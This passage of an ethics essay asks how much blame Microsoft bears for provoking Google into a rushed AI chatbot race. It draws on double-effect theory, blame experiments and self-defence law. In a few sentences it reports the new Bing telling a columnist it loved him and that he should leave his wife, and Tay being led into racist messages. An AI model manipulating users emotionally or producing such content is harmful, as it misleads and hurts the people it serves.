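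This helps Microsoft's critics. Premise 3 is about blame, so Thomson's objection to double effect, which is about what a person may do, doesn't apply to it. Someone can hold that Microsoft was entitled to launch the new Bing and still think worse of it because its chief executive relished the prospect of a race. Not everyone accepts Scanlon's separation of blame from permissibility. Cavanaugh (2014) replied to him in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* on behalf of natural lawyers, who use double effect to decide hard cases about the deaths of innocent people. If Cavanaugh is right, intention matters to permissibility as well as blame, which would not help Microsoft.

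Ralph Wedgwood raised the more awkward objection that Scanlon conflates intention with motivation. A person's motivation includes what he was trying to do, but also the desires, emotions and beliefs that led him to act. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen invented two pilots to show how much intention and motivation can differ. The first bombs civilians to end the war and keep total civilian deaths as low as she can. She would also make money from the raid, but she ignores that. The second bombs only an ammunition factory, but has no concern for the civilians living near it. The second pilot arguably has the worse attitude to human life, even though only the first aims at anyone's death.

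So premise 3 is true at most when everything else is equal, including how much the agent cares about the people at risk and why it has the aim. For example, a security tester who talks a bank clerk into giving out a password is trying to get the clerk to break the rules, but the bank is paying her to do it.

An aim can also matter because it helps predict what an agent will do next, as Scanlon accepted. If Google had ignored the new Bing, a firm that wanted a response would have had a reason to push harder, while the twin would have been content. But Microsoft's plan to win users worked just as well if Google did not respond, so Nadella had little reason to push harder.

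### Four firms that hurry a rival

Comparing four imaginary firms shows how much aiming to provoke adds to a firm's blame. Each firm launches a chatbot of the same quality on the same day. In each case, a rival responds by releasing its own chatbot two months early, with too little testing, and the rival's chatbot gives dangerous advice to the same number of people.

- The boastful firm wants its rival to respond and says so in an interview.
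- The secretive firm wants the same thing and tells nobody.
- The indifferent firm foresees that its rival will rush and doesn't care.
- The regretful firm foresees it too, wishes it weren't so, and launches anyway.

Perhaps the secretive firm looks like the worst of the four because people imagine it doing more than keeping quiet. If it leaks a false launch date to frighten its rival, it has lied, which is a separate wrong. But if it only keeps its hopes to itself, as most companies do, it is hard to see why it should be more to blame than the boastful firm.

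The indifferent firm aims only at its own success, so by premise 3 it should be less to blame than the boastful firm. But the boastful firm might have hoped for a careful response and been dismayed by the one it got, whereas the indifferent firm knew that people would probably get hurt and didn't care. Like Lippert-Rasmussen's second pilot, the indifferent firm can be more to blame without aiming at anything bad. If the boastful firm is just as indifferent to the public, it is slightly more to blame, because it wanted a contest it knew to be dangerous, while the other firm only accepted one.

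How much credit the regretful firm deserves depends on what it did because of its regret. A chief executive who published his safety tests so that his rival could use them, or who delayed the launch for as long as he could, would have shown some real concern even if the rival rushed anyway. If he only felt bad about it, he may not be callous, but he is otherwise just as much to blame.

Microsoft is closest to the boastful firm in wanting a response. We don't know its attitude to a careless response, because Nadella never mentioned the possibility. The numbered argument's conclusion is ambiguous, because "a firm that only foresaw" Google's hurrying could be the indifferent firm or the regretful one. Microsoft is probably more to blame than a firm that foresaw the danger, regretted it and tried to reduce it. It is hardly more to blame than a firm that foresaw the danger and didn't care, and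 may be less to blame. In both comparisons, the difference in blame comes mostly from how much each firm cared about the public, and the wish to provoke adds little.

### Taking credit for Google's response

Nadella wanted Google to respond, and he told Patel that he also wanted people to know Microsoft had made it happen. If he could take credit for Google's response, it seems only fair that he should take some blame for any harm that response caused.

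If Google had responded well to Microsoft's provocation, Nadella would have claimed the credit, even though Google would have been just as free not to respond. So he can't say that a bad response had nothing to do with Microsoft because Google chose it.

Claiming credit for something doesn't make a person responsible for it. A man who boasts that he made it rain isn't to blame for the flood. If Microsoft had little to do with Google's haste, then Nadella's boast was partly false and can't make Microsoft answerable for ChatGPT's effect on Google. The boast still shows that he would have been glad to be the cause.

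A claim to credit also covers only some of what follows. A piano teacher who says she made a pupil practise can take credit for the practising. If he practises until he injures his wrist, she can truthfully say she never wanted that, but not that she had nothing to do with his practising. If she knew he tended to overdo things, she should have warned him. Similarly, Nadella can disown the carelessness of Google's response if he neither wanted it nor had good reason to expect it, but he can't disown the response itself. Pierce reported that Nadella later called the remark exuberance in court, but taking back a boast doesn't change what he wanted when he made it.

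### Whether being open about it helps

There is a good case that Nadella's candour about wanting to provoke Google lessens the blame. Google's leaders could read the interview, see that Microsoft hoped to provoke them, and decide not to rush. Journalists and regulators could read it too. They would not have had that chance if he had kept his aim secret.

Being open also carries a risk for the speaker. Chakroff, Thomas and colleagues (2015) cite earlier evidence that people use indirect speech to reduce their public accountability. They also cite findings that people are more willing to act unethically when something hides the nature of the act, so they will more readily steal tokens worth $10 than $10 in cash. By that reasoning, a chief executive who states his aim outright makes it harder to deceive himself and everyone else. But Nadella's word "dance" makes the contest sound pleasant, even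 though Google would have to spend heavily to protect its business. It would have been more candid to say he wanted people to know that Microsoft had forced Google into an expensive race, though that would have made him less popular.

Openness can also make a provocation more effective. In the duelling case from 1616, Taverner gave in only when Bird threatened to proclaim him a coward. A company may likewise find it harder to wait once its investors have read a public challenge. When the head of one of the world's largest companies says he would be proud to have started a race, other executives may conclude that starting one is something to be proud of.

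Because Nadella was open about his aim, he can't be accused of tricking Google, and outsiders can hold him to what he said. His candour doesn't make the aim any better. It would count for more in his favour if it had required some sacrifice, but he was enjoying himself at the time.

### How people judge such cases

The best-known experiment on how people judge companies like these is about a chairman much like the head of the indifferent firm. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a short story. In it, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and the environment is harmed. In half the copies, the programme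 would help the environment instead.

Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who doesn't care whether his order moves soldiers into the line of fire or out of it. Of those who read about the harmful order, 77% called the effect intentional, compared with 30% for the helpful one. Across the two experiments, people gave the uncaring leader an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame when he did harm, but 1.4 out of 6 for praise when he did good.

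The scale stops at 6, so an aim to do harm could have added at most 1.2 points to the blame. Knobe didn't test a chairman who wanted to harm the environment, but the ratings suggest that ordinary people already put heavy blame on someone who foresees harm and doesn't care, as in the comparison of the four firms. The low ratings for praise also bear on Nadella's claim to credit. People seem to credit someone for a good effect only if he was trying to bring it about, but they will blame him for a bad effect that he merely ignored. So anyone who did enough to get credit for a rival's response also did more than enough to be blamed for it.

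If people are more willing to call an effect intentional when they disapprove of it, as the results suggest, then critics of Microsoft who already dislike the AI race will find it easy to believe that Nadella meant Google to be careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about double effect in general, that people may first decide a harm was wrong and then call it intended.

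*Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015) tested a case closer to provocation. In its first study, 78 American adults read online about a government that causes a food shortage, after which hungry industrial workers raid a village and kill people. The government caused the shortage either on purpose, to get the workers to attack, or by accident. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that each party was to blame, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement. Average blame for the government was 6.27 when it had plotted the raid and 5.05 when it hadn't. Average blame for the workers was lower when the government had plotted the raid (4.35, compared with 5.32), although they knew nothing about the plot and were just as hungry in both versions.

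In a second study, with 334 people, the government always plotted an attack on the same village. If the workers attacked a different village, people blamed them slightly more (4.27 against 3.89) but blamed the government just as much. In further studies with 189, 405 and 300 people, which used four different stories, readers again put less blame on people whom someone had set up on purpose, seemingly because they thought the plotter had made the others act. In the last study, average agreement that the plotter "made" them do it was 5.27 when the plotter meant it to happen and 3.51 when it was an accident, though readers didn't think the circumstances themselves had more influence in the first case.

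If people judged Microsoft and Google in the same way, proof that Nadella meant to make Google release a careless chatbot would raise the blame for Microsoft and lower it for Google. If he wanted a response but got a different kind than he hoped for, Google's blame should fall by less. *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020) gives some reasons why people hold responsible both the one who decides on an act and the one who carries it out. Google both decided to release Bard and released it, so people have plenty of reason to blame it whatever they think of Microsoft.

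But Phillips and Shaw's experiments don't test premise 3. In their main story, the plotting government wanted the raid, knew it would happen and "felt great" about it, while the clumsy government did not foresee it and "felt terrible." The extra blame might therefore come from the foresight or the gloating. To isolate the effect of the aim, they would have needed a government that knew the workers would attack but caused the shortage for some other reason. The workers also didn't know anyone was manipulating them, so the studies can't show whether people would blame an open provoker less.

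Experiments also suggest that people let provokers off too lightly. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) describes a real case from 2005. The drug company Merck had sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the price, and some patients' monthly bills went from $160 to $1,100. In an experiment based on this case, 150 people read about a company that either raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill or sold the rights to a smaller company that raised it to $15. People who saw only one version rated the direct increase as more unethical, at 6.85 on a scale from 1 to 10, against 5.05 for the sale. A third group, who saw both, thought the sale was worse. The same reversal appeared with stories about toxic waste and air pollution.

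They then kept the final price at $9 in every version and asked 518 people in Kentucky to rate one version each:

| What the company did | Average rating (10 is most unethical) |
|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 |
| Sold the rights to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 |
| Sold the rights, knowing that the buyer would raise it | 6.35 |
| Hired another firm to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 |

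When 43 other people compared all four versions, they rated the company that knew what the buyer would do almost as harshly as the one that raised the price itself (5.77 against 5.92). In another experiment, 142 people rated the sale, some after reading a suggestion that the company might have sold the drug to avoid bad press. Those who read this first rated the sale 5.42, and those who read it afterwards rated it 4.40. Paharia and colleagues concluded that leniency towards indirect harm is a bias that arises largely because people don't ask why somebody would act through another.

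Nadella's remark may have the same effect as that suggestion about bad press. Without the remark, most people would look only at Google, because Google released Bard. The remark prompts them to ask what Microsoft wanted. If Paharia and colleagues are right, the extra blame they then feel partly corrects an earlier mistake. But the drug company in their stories handed over its product and made money from the deal that raised the price. Microsoft gave Google nothing and had no arrangement with it, so some leniency toward Microsoft may be justified.

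Other findings suggest that people's judgments depend on things that shouldn't matter. As Phillips and Shaw describe it, Cushman (2008) found that people punish a failed attempt to do harm more when no harm happens than when the intended harm comes about through an independent cause. If so, people who think ChatGPT, not Microsoft, hurried Google will probably judge Microsoft less harshly than they would have if Google had never hurried. But Nadella's aim would be the same in both cases, and Microsoft would have contributed nothing to the result in either.

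Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review a large body of such research and find that the weight people give to intentions varies with culture, time pressure, the kind of wrong and who did it. They argue that people look into a wrongdoer's intentions when it seems worth the effort. Signs that a harm was unintentional count for more when the wrongdoer is a relative than when he is a stranger. Something similar may happen with companies. A loyal Microsoft customer and a Google engineer could read the same interview and disagree about how much the intention matters.

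These findings don't settle whether the provocation makes Microsoft more to blame. Knobe himself wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" even on what counts as intentional, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* sets out the usual objection that facts about how people think can't establish how they ought to think. But the same article describes a more modest use for such experiments, which is to find out when people's judgments are unreliable. In Paharia and colleagues' studies, people who could compare the direct and indirect cases were less lenient towards the indirect one than people who saw only one case. This is a reason to distrust a first impression that only Google was at fault. Knobe's results also give us reason to distrust a first impression that Nadella must have meant Google to be careless.

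## Provoking a rival, then pleading competitive pressure

A firm that releases AI too early can say it had no choice because its rivals were about to do the same. This excuse seems weaker if the firm wanted its rivals to hurry. If Microsoft set out to make Google respond, and then cut its own testing because Google was responding, it would be blaming pressure it had helped create. Criminal lawyers have argued for decades about a similar case, in which someone provokes a fight and then claims self-defense.

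### Losing the right of self-defence

A man goes into a bar wanting to hurt another customer without going to prison for it. He insults the customer until the customer swings at him, then breaks the customer's jaw and says he was defending himself. Anyone else facing that punch could have hit back. But most American courts would reject this man's plea, because he provoked the attack to get an excuse for his own violence. Writers on self-defence call him a provocateur.

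State legislatures have written the rule in different ways, and Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, thought many had written it badly. Some statutes took the defence away from anyone who "provoked" the attack, whatever he had meant to do. Read literally, they would deny the defence to a man whose neighbour attacked him over the colour of his house. Other statutes took it away only from the "initial aggressor." That man would keep his defence under these, but they ignored whether an aggressor had given the first shove deliberately or by accident.

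Robinson also thought that courts were punishing provocateurs for the wrong act. Suppose a man wants to destroy his enemy's farm. He starts a forest fire that threatens a town, so that somebody will have to burn the farm as a firebreak, and then he burns it himself. If a court took away his defence for burning the farm, he would have less reason to save the town, and the farmer could lawfully stop him. A neighbour who helped him burn it would be acting lawfully, while the man who started the fire would be committing arson. Robinson would instead treat both men as justified in burning the farm, but hold the first man guilty of intentionally causing its destruction, because that was his aim when he started the forest fire. If he had only known there was a risk that somebody would have to burn the farm, he would be guilty of causing the loss recklessly.

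Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, thinks there is no special puzzle here. He thinks we should judge each act separately, asking whether the person was to blame for it when he did it. On this view, the man in the bar was wrong to start the insults but may still have been entitled to ward off the punch. Alexander also thinks that results don't affect blame, so the man is fully to blame once he has knowingly created the danger, even if the other customer leaves without throwing a punch.

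Christopher reports in *Exculpation as Inculpation* (2017) that criminal courts generally refuse a defence that the defendant contrived, while most theorists would allow it and punish him for contriving it. Farrell, for example, would let such a defendant plead self-defence (*What Should We Say about Contrived 'Self-Defense' Defenses?*, 2013).

Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, is closer to the courts. She finds it odd to say that a man does wrong when he sets up a killing but is justified when he carries it out. She argues that provocateurs lose the right to fight back "for the very simple reason that they start the fight." But unlike someone who throws the first punch, a provocateur doesn't make it permissible to attack him. In her example, which comes from a Washington State judge, a white supremacist shouts racial insults at the funeral of a civil rights leader. The mourners rush at him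 and he shoots several of them. Ferzan thinks the mourners had no right to attack him and that he had no right to shoot.

She limits the rule to people who know they are creating a risk and have no good enough reason to do so. If a bully threatens to shoot a woman for leaving her house, she can predict what will happen if she leaves. She is still entitled to go out and defend herself, because otherwise bullies could decide where everyone else was allowed to go.

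The philosopher Lisa Hecht objected that Ferzan makes a provocateur's rights depend on his own predictions, since the provocateur loses the right to resist only as much force as he foresaw. A man who makes a mild joke about somebody's mother, expecting a knife attack, would lose the right to defend himself against it, while a man who says something far crueller but expects only a shove would keep that right. Oddly, someone who throws a punch could also end up with more protection than someone who only spoke, because an aggressor keeps the right to protect himself against a wildly excessive reply.

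Hecht would instead reduce a provocateur's defensive rights in proportion to his share of responsibility for the attack. The provocateur could still protect himself, but with less force than an innocent person could use. Her objection to Ferzan's rule is serious when the rule is applied to companies, because the rule would give executives a reason not to think about how their rivals might respond. Microsoft, for example, would have a better excuse the less Nadella had foreseen.

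### Carrying the rule over to firms

Suppose Microsoft had launched a thoroughly tested Bing, watched Google rush to respond, and only then cut its testing. On Ferzan's view, if the launch was an unjustified provocation, Microsoft could not complain of any pressure it had foreseen. On Hecht's view, it would lose only part of its excuse, and probably a small part, because ChatGPT had put most of the pressure on Google. Robinson and Alexander would judge the cut in testing as they would at any other firm, and would ask separately whether Microsoft had been wrong to provoke Google.

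These approaches differ, but they reach a fairly similar result: a provoker shouldn't be excused more than a firm that faced the same pressure without provoking anyone. Robinson's approach has the practical advantage of still giving the provoker a reason to behave well once the race is under way. If Microsoft had already lost every excuse by starting the race, it would have none left to lose by being careless later.

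But Microsoft began to hurry before Google had responded to it at all.

### Microsoft's own loss of caution

Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* reprints a New York Times investigation from April 2023, based on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees of the two companies. Around May 2022, ethicists and other Microsoft employees warned in writing about the technology behind a planned chatbot. They thought it could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. That summer Nadella decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it.

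In October 2022, Microsoft broke up most of its Ethics and Society team, which advised product designers on possible harms. The reorganisation cut the team to about seven people, from a peak of about 30 in 2020, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. John Montgomery, a vice president, then told the remaining members that the pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very very high." Fortune (2023) reported that the two men wanted the latest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed."

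Microsoft can't excuse any of this by pointing to Google's response, which hadn't happened yet. Nadella's push that summer even came before ChatGPT. But Microsoft could point to Google's lead in research. ITPro's *Internal emails reveal the fear that prompted Microsoft's OpenAI investment* describes 2019 emails, disclosed in the antitrust case, in which Scott warned Nadella and Bill Gates about how good Google's AI was. Microsoft then invested in OpenAI partly out of fear of falling behind. So Nadella could fairly say that he had been trying to catch up with Google for years before he provoked it.

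That is a good explanation of why Microsoft wanted better AI, but not of why it had to release a chatbot so quickly. Google was mostly keeping its own chatbots private, and in 2020 it had judged one of them, Meena, too risky to release. Since Google was being cautious, Microsoft had time to be cautious too.

Within ten days of the new Bing's launch, the chatbot had told a New York Times columnist, Kevin Roose, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions in each conversation, because long conversations seemed to bring out the worst replies. Fortune wrote that Microsoft's safeguards had failed to stop Bing from "behaving like a toxic creep." Microsoft had some warning that a chatbot could misbehave, because it had withdrawn an earlier one, Tay, after users got it to produce racist messages.

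The remaining ethics staff also recorded less obvious problems after the launch. People might depend on Bing too much, believe its mistakes, or think it was human because it called itself "I" and used emojis.

The competitive-pressure excuse appears most clearly in Schillace's email, sent in March 2023, the month after the launch. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about fixable problems because, he wrote, when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company with a product "is the long-term winner just because they got started first," and the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks." By then Google had announced Bard and was about to release it. Some of the pressure Schillace felt therefore probably came from a race his own chief executive had announced a month earlier.

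This is the closest Microsoft came to resembling the man in the bar, and the resemblance is slight. Schillace was one executive telling colleagues what to do next. The lines the Times quoted don't mention Google, and nothing suggests that anyone at Microsoft had provoked Google to get an excuse for cutting corners. His argument was also weak as business history. In the week of the launch, Nadella himself had recalled how Google overtook AltaVista, an earlier search engine.

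The same month, Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off what was left of the Ethics and Society team. The layoffs are weaker evidence that Microsoft was giving up caution for speed than the timing suggests. Microsoft was cutting about 10,000 jobs (Bove 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*), and Meta, Amazon and Twitter cut similar teams around then. Twitter cut its ethical AI team in November 2022, within a week of Elon Musk taking over, for reasons unrelated to Bing. Montgomery's remark about pressure from the top is better evidence.

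Microsoft publicly denied that it had given up any. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, said that six years of work on AI ethics had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully." Three people told the Times that ethics experts working on the chatbot couldn't find out what data OpenAI had used to develop its systems. Crampton replied that key people did have access to the training data and that experts across the company had worked on Bing. A spokesperson told Bove that Microsoft still had "hundreds" of people working on AI ethics and had been moving that work into its product teams.

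Schillace cited competitive pressure internally as a reason to hurry, while Microsoft's public defence was that it had been careful. If that defence is true, Microsoft needs no excuse. It would find it hard to plead competitive pressure as well, because saying that rivals left it no time to be careful would mean admitting that it had not been careful.

### Why a product launch is not an attack

A person who acts in self-defence hurts the attacker, but a firm that rushes out a chatbot to keep up with a rival puts its own users at risk, and they haven't attacked anybody. The rival hasn't attacked the firm either, since no firm has a right to keep its customers when someone else offers them a better product. So competitive pressure would be a poor plea of self-defence even for a firm that had never provoked anyone.

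A plea of competitive pressure is more like Robinson's firebreak case, in which a man burns an innocent farmer's field to save a town. Lawyers call this defense a choice of evils, and it works only if the act avoids more harm than it causes. Robinson also describes a speeding driver who must either hit two pedestrians or crash into a grocery shop. The driver may be right to hit the shop, but he is still answerable for speeding.

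Microsoft would find it hard to show that holding back the new Bing would have done more harm than releasing it. Waiting another six months would have lost it some publicity and perhaps part of its lead over Google, and it had few search customers to lose. None of that is worse than giving millions of people a chatbot that invents facts and tells some of them to leave their wives. The provocateur rule therefore takes away an excuse that was already weak in Microsoft's case.

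Some AI companies offer a better version of the excuse, which is that if careful firms slow down, careless ones will win and the public will be worse off. If they are right, they do face a choice of evils, and the harm they want to avoid is to the public, not to themselves. But a firm that makes this argument has a strong reason not to provoke anyone, because every rival it goads into moving faster makes the danger it says it is trying to prevent more likely.

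The Model Penal Code, a set of model laws that many American states have drawn on, denies the defence of duress to someone who recklessly put himself in a position where others would probably threaten him. A man who joins a violent gang, for example, can't easily plead later that the gang forced him to commit a robbery. By analogy, a firm that recklessly starts a race couldn't plead that the race forced it to be careless.

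Robinson thought even this rule was too crude, because a person can risk being threatened without risking being forced into any particular crime. The analogous question is whether Nadella, by inviting a race, also risked making Microsoft careless. He had good reason to think he did, because the company had already cut its ethics team to seven people and he was one of the two executives pressuring everyone else.

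### How much blame stays with Google

Criminal law also has a defence for people who respond to provocation. If a man kills in a sudden rage after serious provocation, a jury may convict him of manslaughter instead of murder. Scholars disagree about why. Some think that losing self-control partly excuses him, and others think that the victim partly deserved what happened. According to Ferzan, the legal scholars Mitchell Berman and Ian Farrell think the defence needs both.

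Google can't claim either. Nadella's remark was no more than cheeky, and Google's leaders had plenty of time to calm down and a legal department to advise them. They released Bard sixteen weeks after ChatGPT appeared and six weeks after Microsoft launched the new Bing. A person who attacks someone six weeks after an insult is usually guilty of the full crime, even without legal advice beforehand.

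The Times reported that after ChatGPT came out, Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, met executives on a council that reviews the company's advanced technology. In a recording, Gennai, who oversaw the product reviewers, recalled Walker telling the executives that releasing AI was the company's priority and saying, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives said they would keep up safety standards.

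People familiar with the matter said that when Gennai overruled her reviewers in March, she edited the risk document to remove their recommendation against releasing Bard. Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

If Gennai is right, Google had arranged things so that the people who knew most about Bard's dangers had no say in whether to release it, and whoever made that decision was not in a rage.

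Google's leaders also don't seem to want the excuse that a race made them careless, and they would struggle to use it after saying that Google isn't racing. PYMNTS's *Google Says AI ‘Not a Race’ as Microsoft Launches Upgrades* quotes Pichai objecting to people who "reduce this moment to just a competitive AI race." He wrote that "the race to build AI responsibly" mattered more.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, was also under pressure, although Nadella hadn't provoked it. On 27 January 2023, before the Bing launch, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) published a report based on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. They said the attention ChatGPT was getting had led people inside both companies to push for faster releases. At Meta, employees had circulated memos urging the company to speed up its approval of AI products.

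Hecht suggests a way to divide responsibility for an outcome into shares that add up to 100%, adapting an idea from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne. Suppose a thief threatens to slap a woman unless she hands over her wallet, and the threat raises the chance that she will do it from zero to 20%. If she hands it over, the thief is responsible for 20% of that outcome and her own choice for the other 80%. These figures measure how much each contributed to the outcome. They don't mean that the woman did anything wrong, so similar figures for Google and Microsoft wouldn't by themselves show how to divide the blame between them.

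Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT had already made it 80% likely that Google would rush out a chatbot, and the new Bing raised this to 90%. By the same method, Microsoft would be responsible for 10% of the rush. But Google's choice would also account for only 10%, the remaining chance that it would hold back. The other 80% would be due to ChatGPT and whatever else had already made Google likely to rush.

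This can't be a good measure of blame, because a firm that was almost certain to rush, whatever anyone told it, would be judged almost innocent. Hecht could reply that the method leaves out earlier choices, and that Google had helped to make itself eager, for instance by telling its reviewers to accept lower standards. Counting those choices would move some of the 80% back to Google, but it would also mean tracing every company's habits back to the decisions that formed them, and nobody could calculate that.

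The better answer is that blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total, the way compensation does. If bad advice from a chatbot cost a man $10,000 and a court held two companies liable, their payments to him should total $10,000. Ferzan points out that criminal courts aren't limited in this way and can send both a principal and an accomplice to prison for the same crime. Two people who plan a murder together don't split one sentence between them. In Kevin Hart's case, the Appellate Division, Second Department, held that Vasipolli's own recklessness did not absolve Hart of causing his death.

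Google's leaders can therefore be fully to blame for releasing Bard over their reviewers' objections, even if Microsoft is also to blame for encouraging the release. Pressure can still make a wrong less serious, because some temptations are harder to resist than others. But this temptation was not especially hard to resist for a company as rich and dominant as Google.

### Dropping out of a race

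Under most of the statutes that Robinson collected, someone who starts a fight regains the right to defend himself if he stops and makes that clear but the other person keeps attacking. The Kansas statute that Ferzan quotes requires him to withdraw "in good faith" and to show his opponent clearly that he wants the fight to end. But many states never restore the right to someone who provoked the attack as a pretext for violence. Microsoft doesn't seem to have wanted a pretext, so it would probably fall under the more lenient rule.

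Ferzan thinks that withdrawal works better for aggressors than for provocateurs. A man who lowers his fists ends the danger he posed, but a man who has enraged somebody with an insult can't remove the rage by apologizing. Microsoft would have a similar problem with Google. By 2026, Google had been selling AI products for years and had its own reasons to continue, so it would have seen little reason to slow down even if Microsoft had given up on AI altogether.

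Hart argued on appeal that he had dropped out of the race before Vasipolli's crash, and so could not be an accomplice to the harm that Vasipolli did to the Jacofskys. The judges rejected this defence. They said that the jury had to weigh the witnesses' conflicting evidence, and had been entitled to find that Hart hadn't dropped out. They didn't rule out that dropping out could help a racer.

A company's withdrawal would therefore have to be visible to others and come before the harm. Nothing Microsoft does now can change how much it was to blame in February 2023, but withdrawing could affect how much blame it deserves for what happens in the race afterward.

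Withdrawing from the race may not be enough. Ferzan notes that under the Model Penal Code, a person who has joined a conspiracy, or asked someone else to commit a crime, can't clear himself just by changing his mind. He has to stop the crime. One firm can't stop an AI race by itself, so applying this standard strictly to Microsoft would be unfair. But a firm can support rules that would slow every competitor, and slow down before its rivals do.

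### Nadella on pacing in 2026

In *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, an essay published on his personal website on 6 December, Nadella (2026) distinguishes between building more capable AI and making good use of it. He writes that people are debating how to pace the development of more capable AI because nobody yet understands how to scale up models while making sure they are "aligned and safe." He says this is becoming more of a problem as AI moves into areas such as biology and cryptography, where it can do both good and harm. He calls it "the right debate to have" and welcomes the White House Super Intelligence Accord and the industry's coordination with the federal government.

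In 2023 he announced a race, but he now says in public that the speed of AI development is a proper subject for debate. Other firms will read that, as they read the interview in The Verge, and it may make it a little easier for them to slow down. In the two-firm game, a public statement in favour of caution can raise a rival's trust, just as a public challenge can lower it.

But welcoming a debate doesn't commit Microsoft to anything. Nadella's single paragraph on pacing doesn't mention Microsoft's part in the race. After supporting restraint in one race, he turned to the second frontier, which he describes as what people can achieve with AI and at what cost, and wrote that "the race on this frontier is just beginning."

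The two positions are consistent. A race to make AI cheap and useful is probably less dangerous than a race to make it as powerful as possible, though it could still spread a flawed system to thousands of companies before anyone noticed the flaw.

The essay also suits Microsoft's business. Its advice is sensible, and Microsoft wants to sell the tools for following it. Nadella drew on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that searching for information is worthwhile only until another search would cost more than its benefit. Nadella thinks companies should treat AI the same way, and match the model to the job instead of always using the most intelligent one. Constantin (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*, summarised his advice as asking how much intelligence a task is worth before choosing a model.

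Battelle (2026), in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?*, had already made this complaint about an earlier essay. In June, Nadella warned against a world in which a few AI models take all the value from every other industry. Battelle thought Nadella was worried that OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, would take everyone's business, including Microsoft's. Nadella proposed that businesses build their own learning systems that didn't depend on any one AI provider. Battelle noted that this would "conveniently" require them to rely on companies like Microsoft, which had announced its own AI models for businesses the week before.

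In 2023, Nadella wanted a race in search, where Google had most of the market and Microsoft had very little to lose. In 2026, he worried about the power of the companies with the leading models, approved of a debate about pacing those models, and looked forward to a race over cost and usefulness. His statements and Microsoft's position suggest that in both years he preferred the contest in which Microsoft was better placed, though he may also sincerely believe that powerful AI has become too dangerous to rush.

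A slowdown could still be useful if its motive were selfish. If Dana slows down because the car is low on petrol, the people crossing the road are just as safe as if Dana had felt remorse. The motive therefore hardly matters when judging what the public should want from Microsoft. It matters more when judging whether Microsoft has made amends for its part in the race, because making amends involves some recognition that there is something to make amends for.

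On this evidence, Nadella's position in 2026 looks like a mixture of strategy and repair, with more strategy. His words are useful to people who want AI companies to slow down, but they require Microsoft to give up very little. The evidence of repair would be stronger if Microsoft held back a profitable product until outsiders had tested it, and Nadella said he hoped his competitors would take just as long. That would be fairly close to what Kansas law requires of a man who has started a fight.

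## The defence that competition is meant to force rivals to respond

A company that wins customers with a better product nearly always forces its rivals to improve theirs, which is one of the main reasons to want companies to compete. So a defender of Microsoft can accept almost everything its critics believe about Nadella's aim and still deny that he did anything wrong, on the grounds that the public should also have wanted the response he wanted from Google.

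The defence is stronger here than in most industries, because Google had gone so long without having to respond to any rival. In *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google was a monopolist and had broken the law to stay one. He wrote that Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, nearly four times all its other search-specific costs combined. Only two notable companies had entered the market in 15 years, and one of them, Neeva, had given up. Nadella told the court that Silicon Valley investors treated search as a "no fly zone."

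Google charged advertisers more than it could have in a competitive market. It could also ignore what its users wanted. It kept 18 months of each person's search history by default, although 74% of users in one survey wanted it to keep less than a year of it. A Google witness said that 13 months "felt like a really weird number," though it would have covered seasonal searches.

Apart from Google, only Microsoft had spent enough to build a search engine that didn't depend on anyone else's, so it was the only established company that could make Google work harder. Nadella promised that real competition would bring publishers more traffic, advertisers better prices and users better answers. His defenders can therefore say that he served the public by forcing Google to respond, and that he was entitled to enjoy doing it.

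### Caution or monopoly

At the 2023 trial, the government and Google disagreed about why Google had kept its chatbots private for so long. The government needed to show that Google's conduct had harmed consumers, and one way was to prove that Google had deliberately delayed a better technology. Alba and Nylen reported that similar arguments had worked in the case that broke up the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s. The government's main evidence was that Google had hesitated for years, then moved within weeks once Microsoft's plans with OpenAI became public. The government argued that Google must therefore have had the technology ready all along.

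Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that it had been "not quite yet responsible" to give the technology to users, because it got facts wrong and could be toxic. He said Google had kept developing it "behind the covers." Alba and Nylen pointed out that Google's executives sound much more confident about its AI when they talk to investors.

The speed of Bard's release doesn't show why Google had waited. A company could release a product quickly because it had been holding back a finished one to protect its profits, or because it lowered its standards and released an unfinished one. The product's condition is better evidence. If Google had been holding back a good product, its own testers should have found little wrong with it, but one of them called Bard a pathological liar. That fits Raghavan's account better than the government's. It doesn't prove that Google waited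 out of caution, because Google could have had good reason to be cautious and still have waited to protect its profits.

Both sides may also have been right. The economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. A company with no serious competitor can take its time over a risky product, because its customers have nowhere else to go. Google may have been careful partly because it could delay without losing many customers. If so, anyone who gave it serious competition was likely to make it somewhat less careful.

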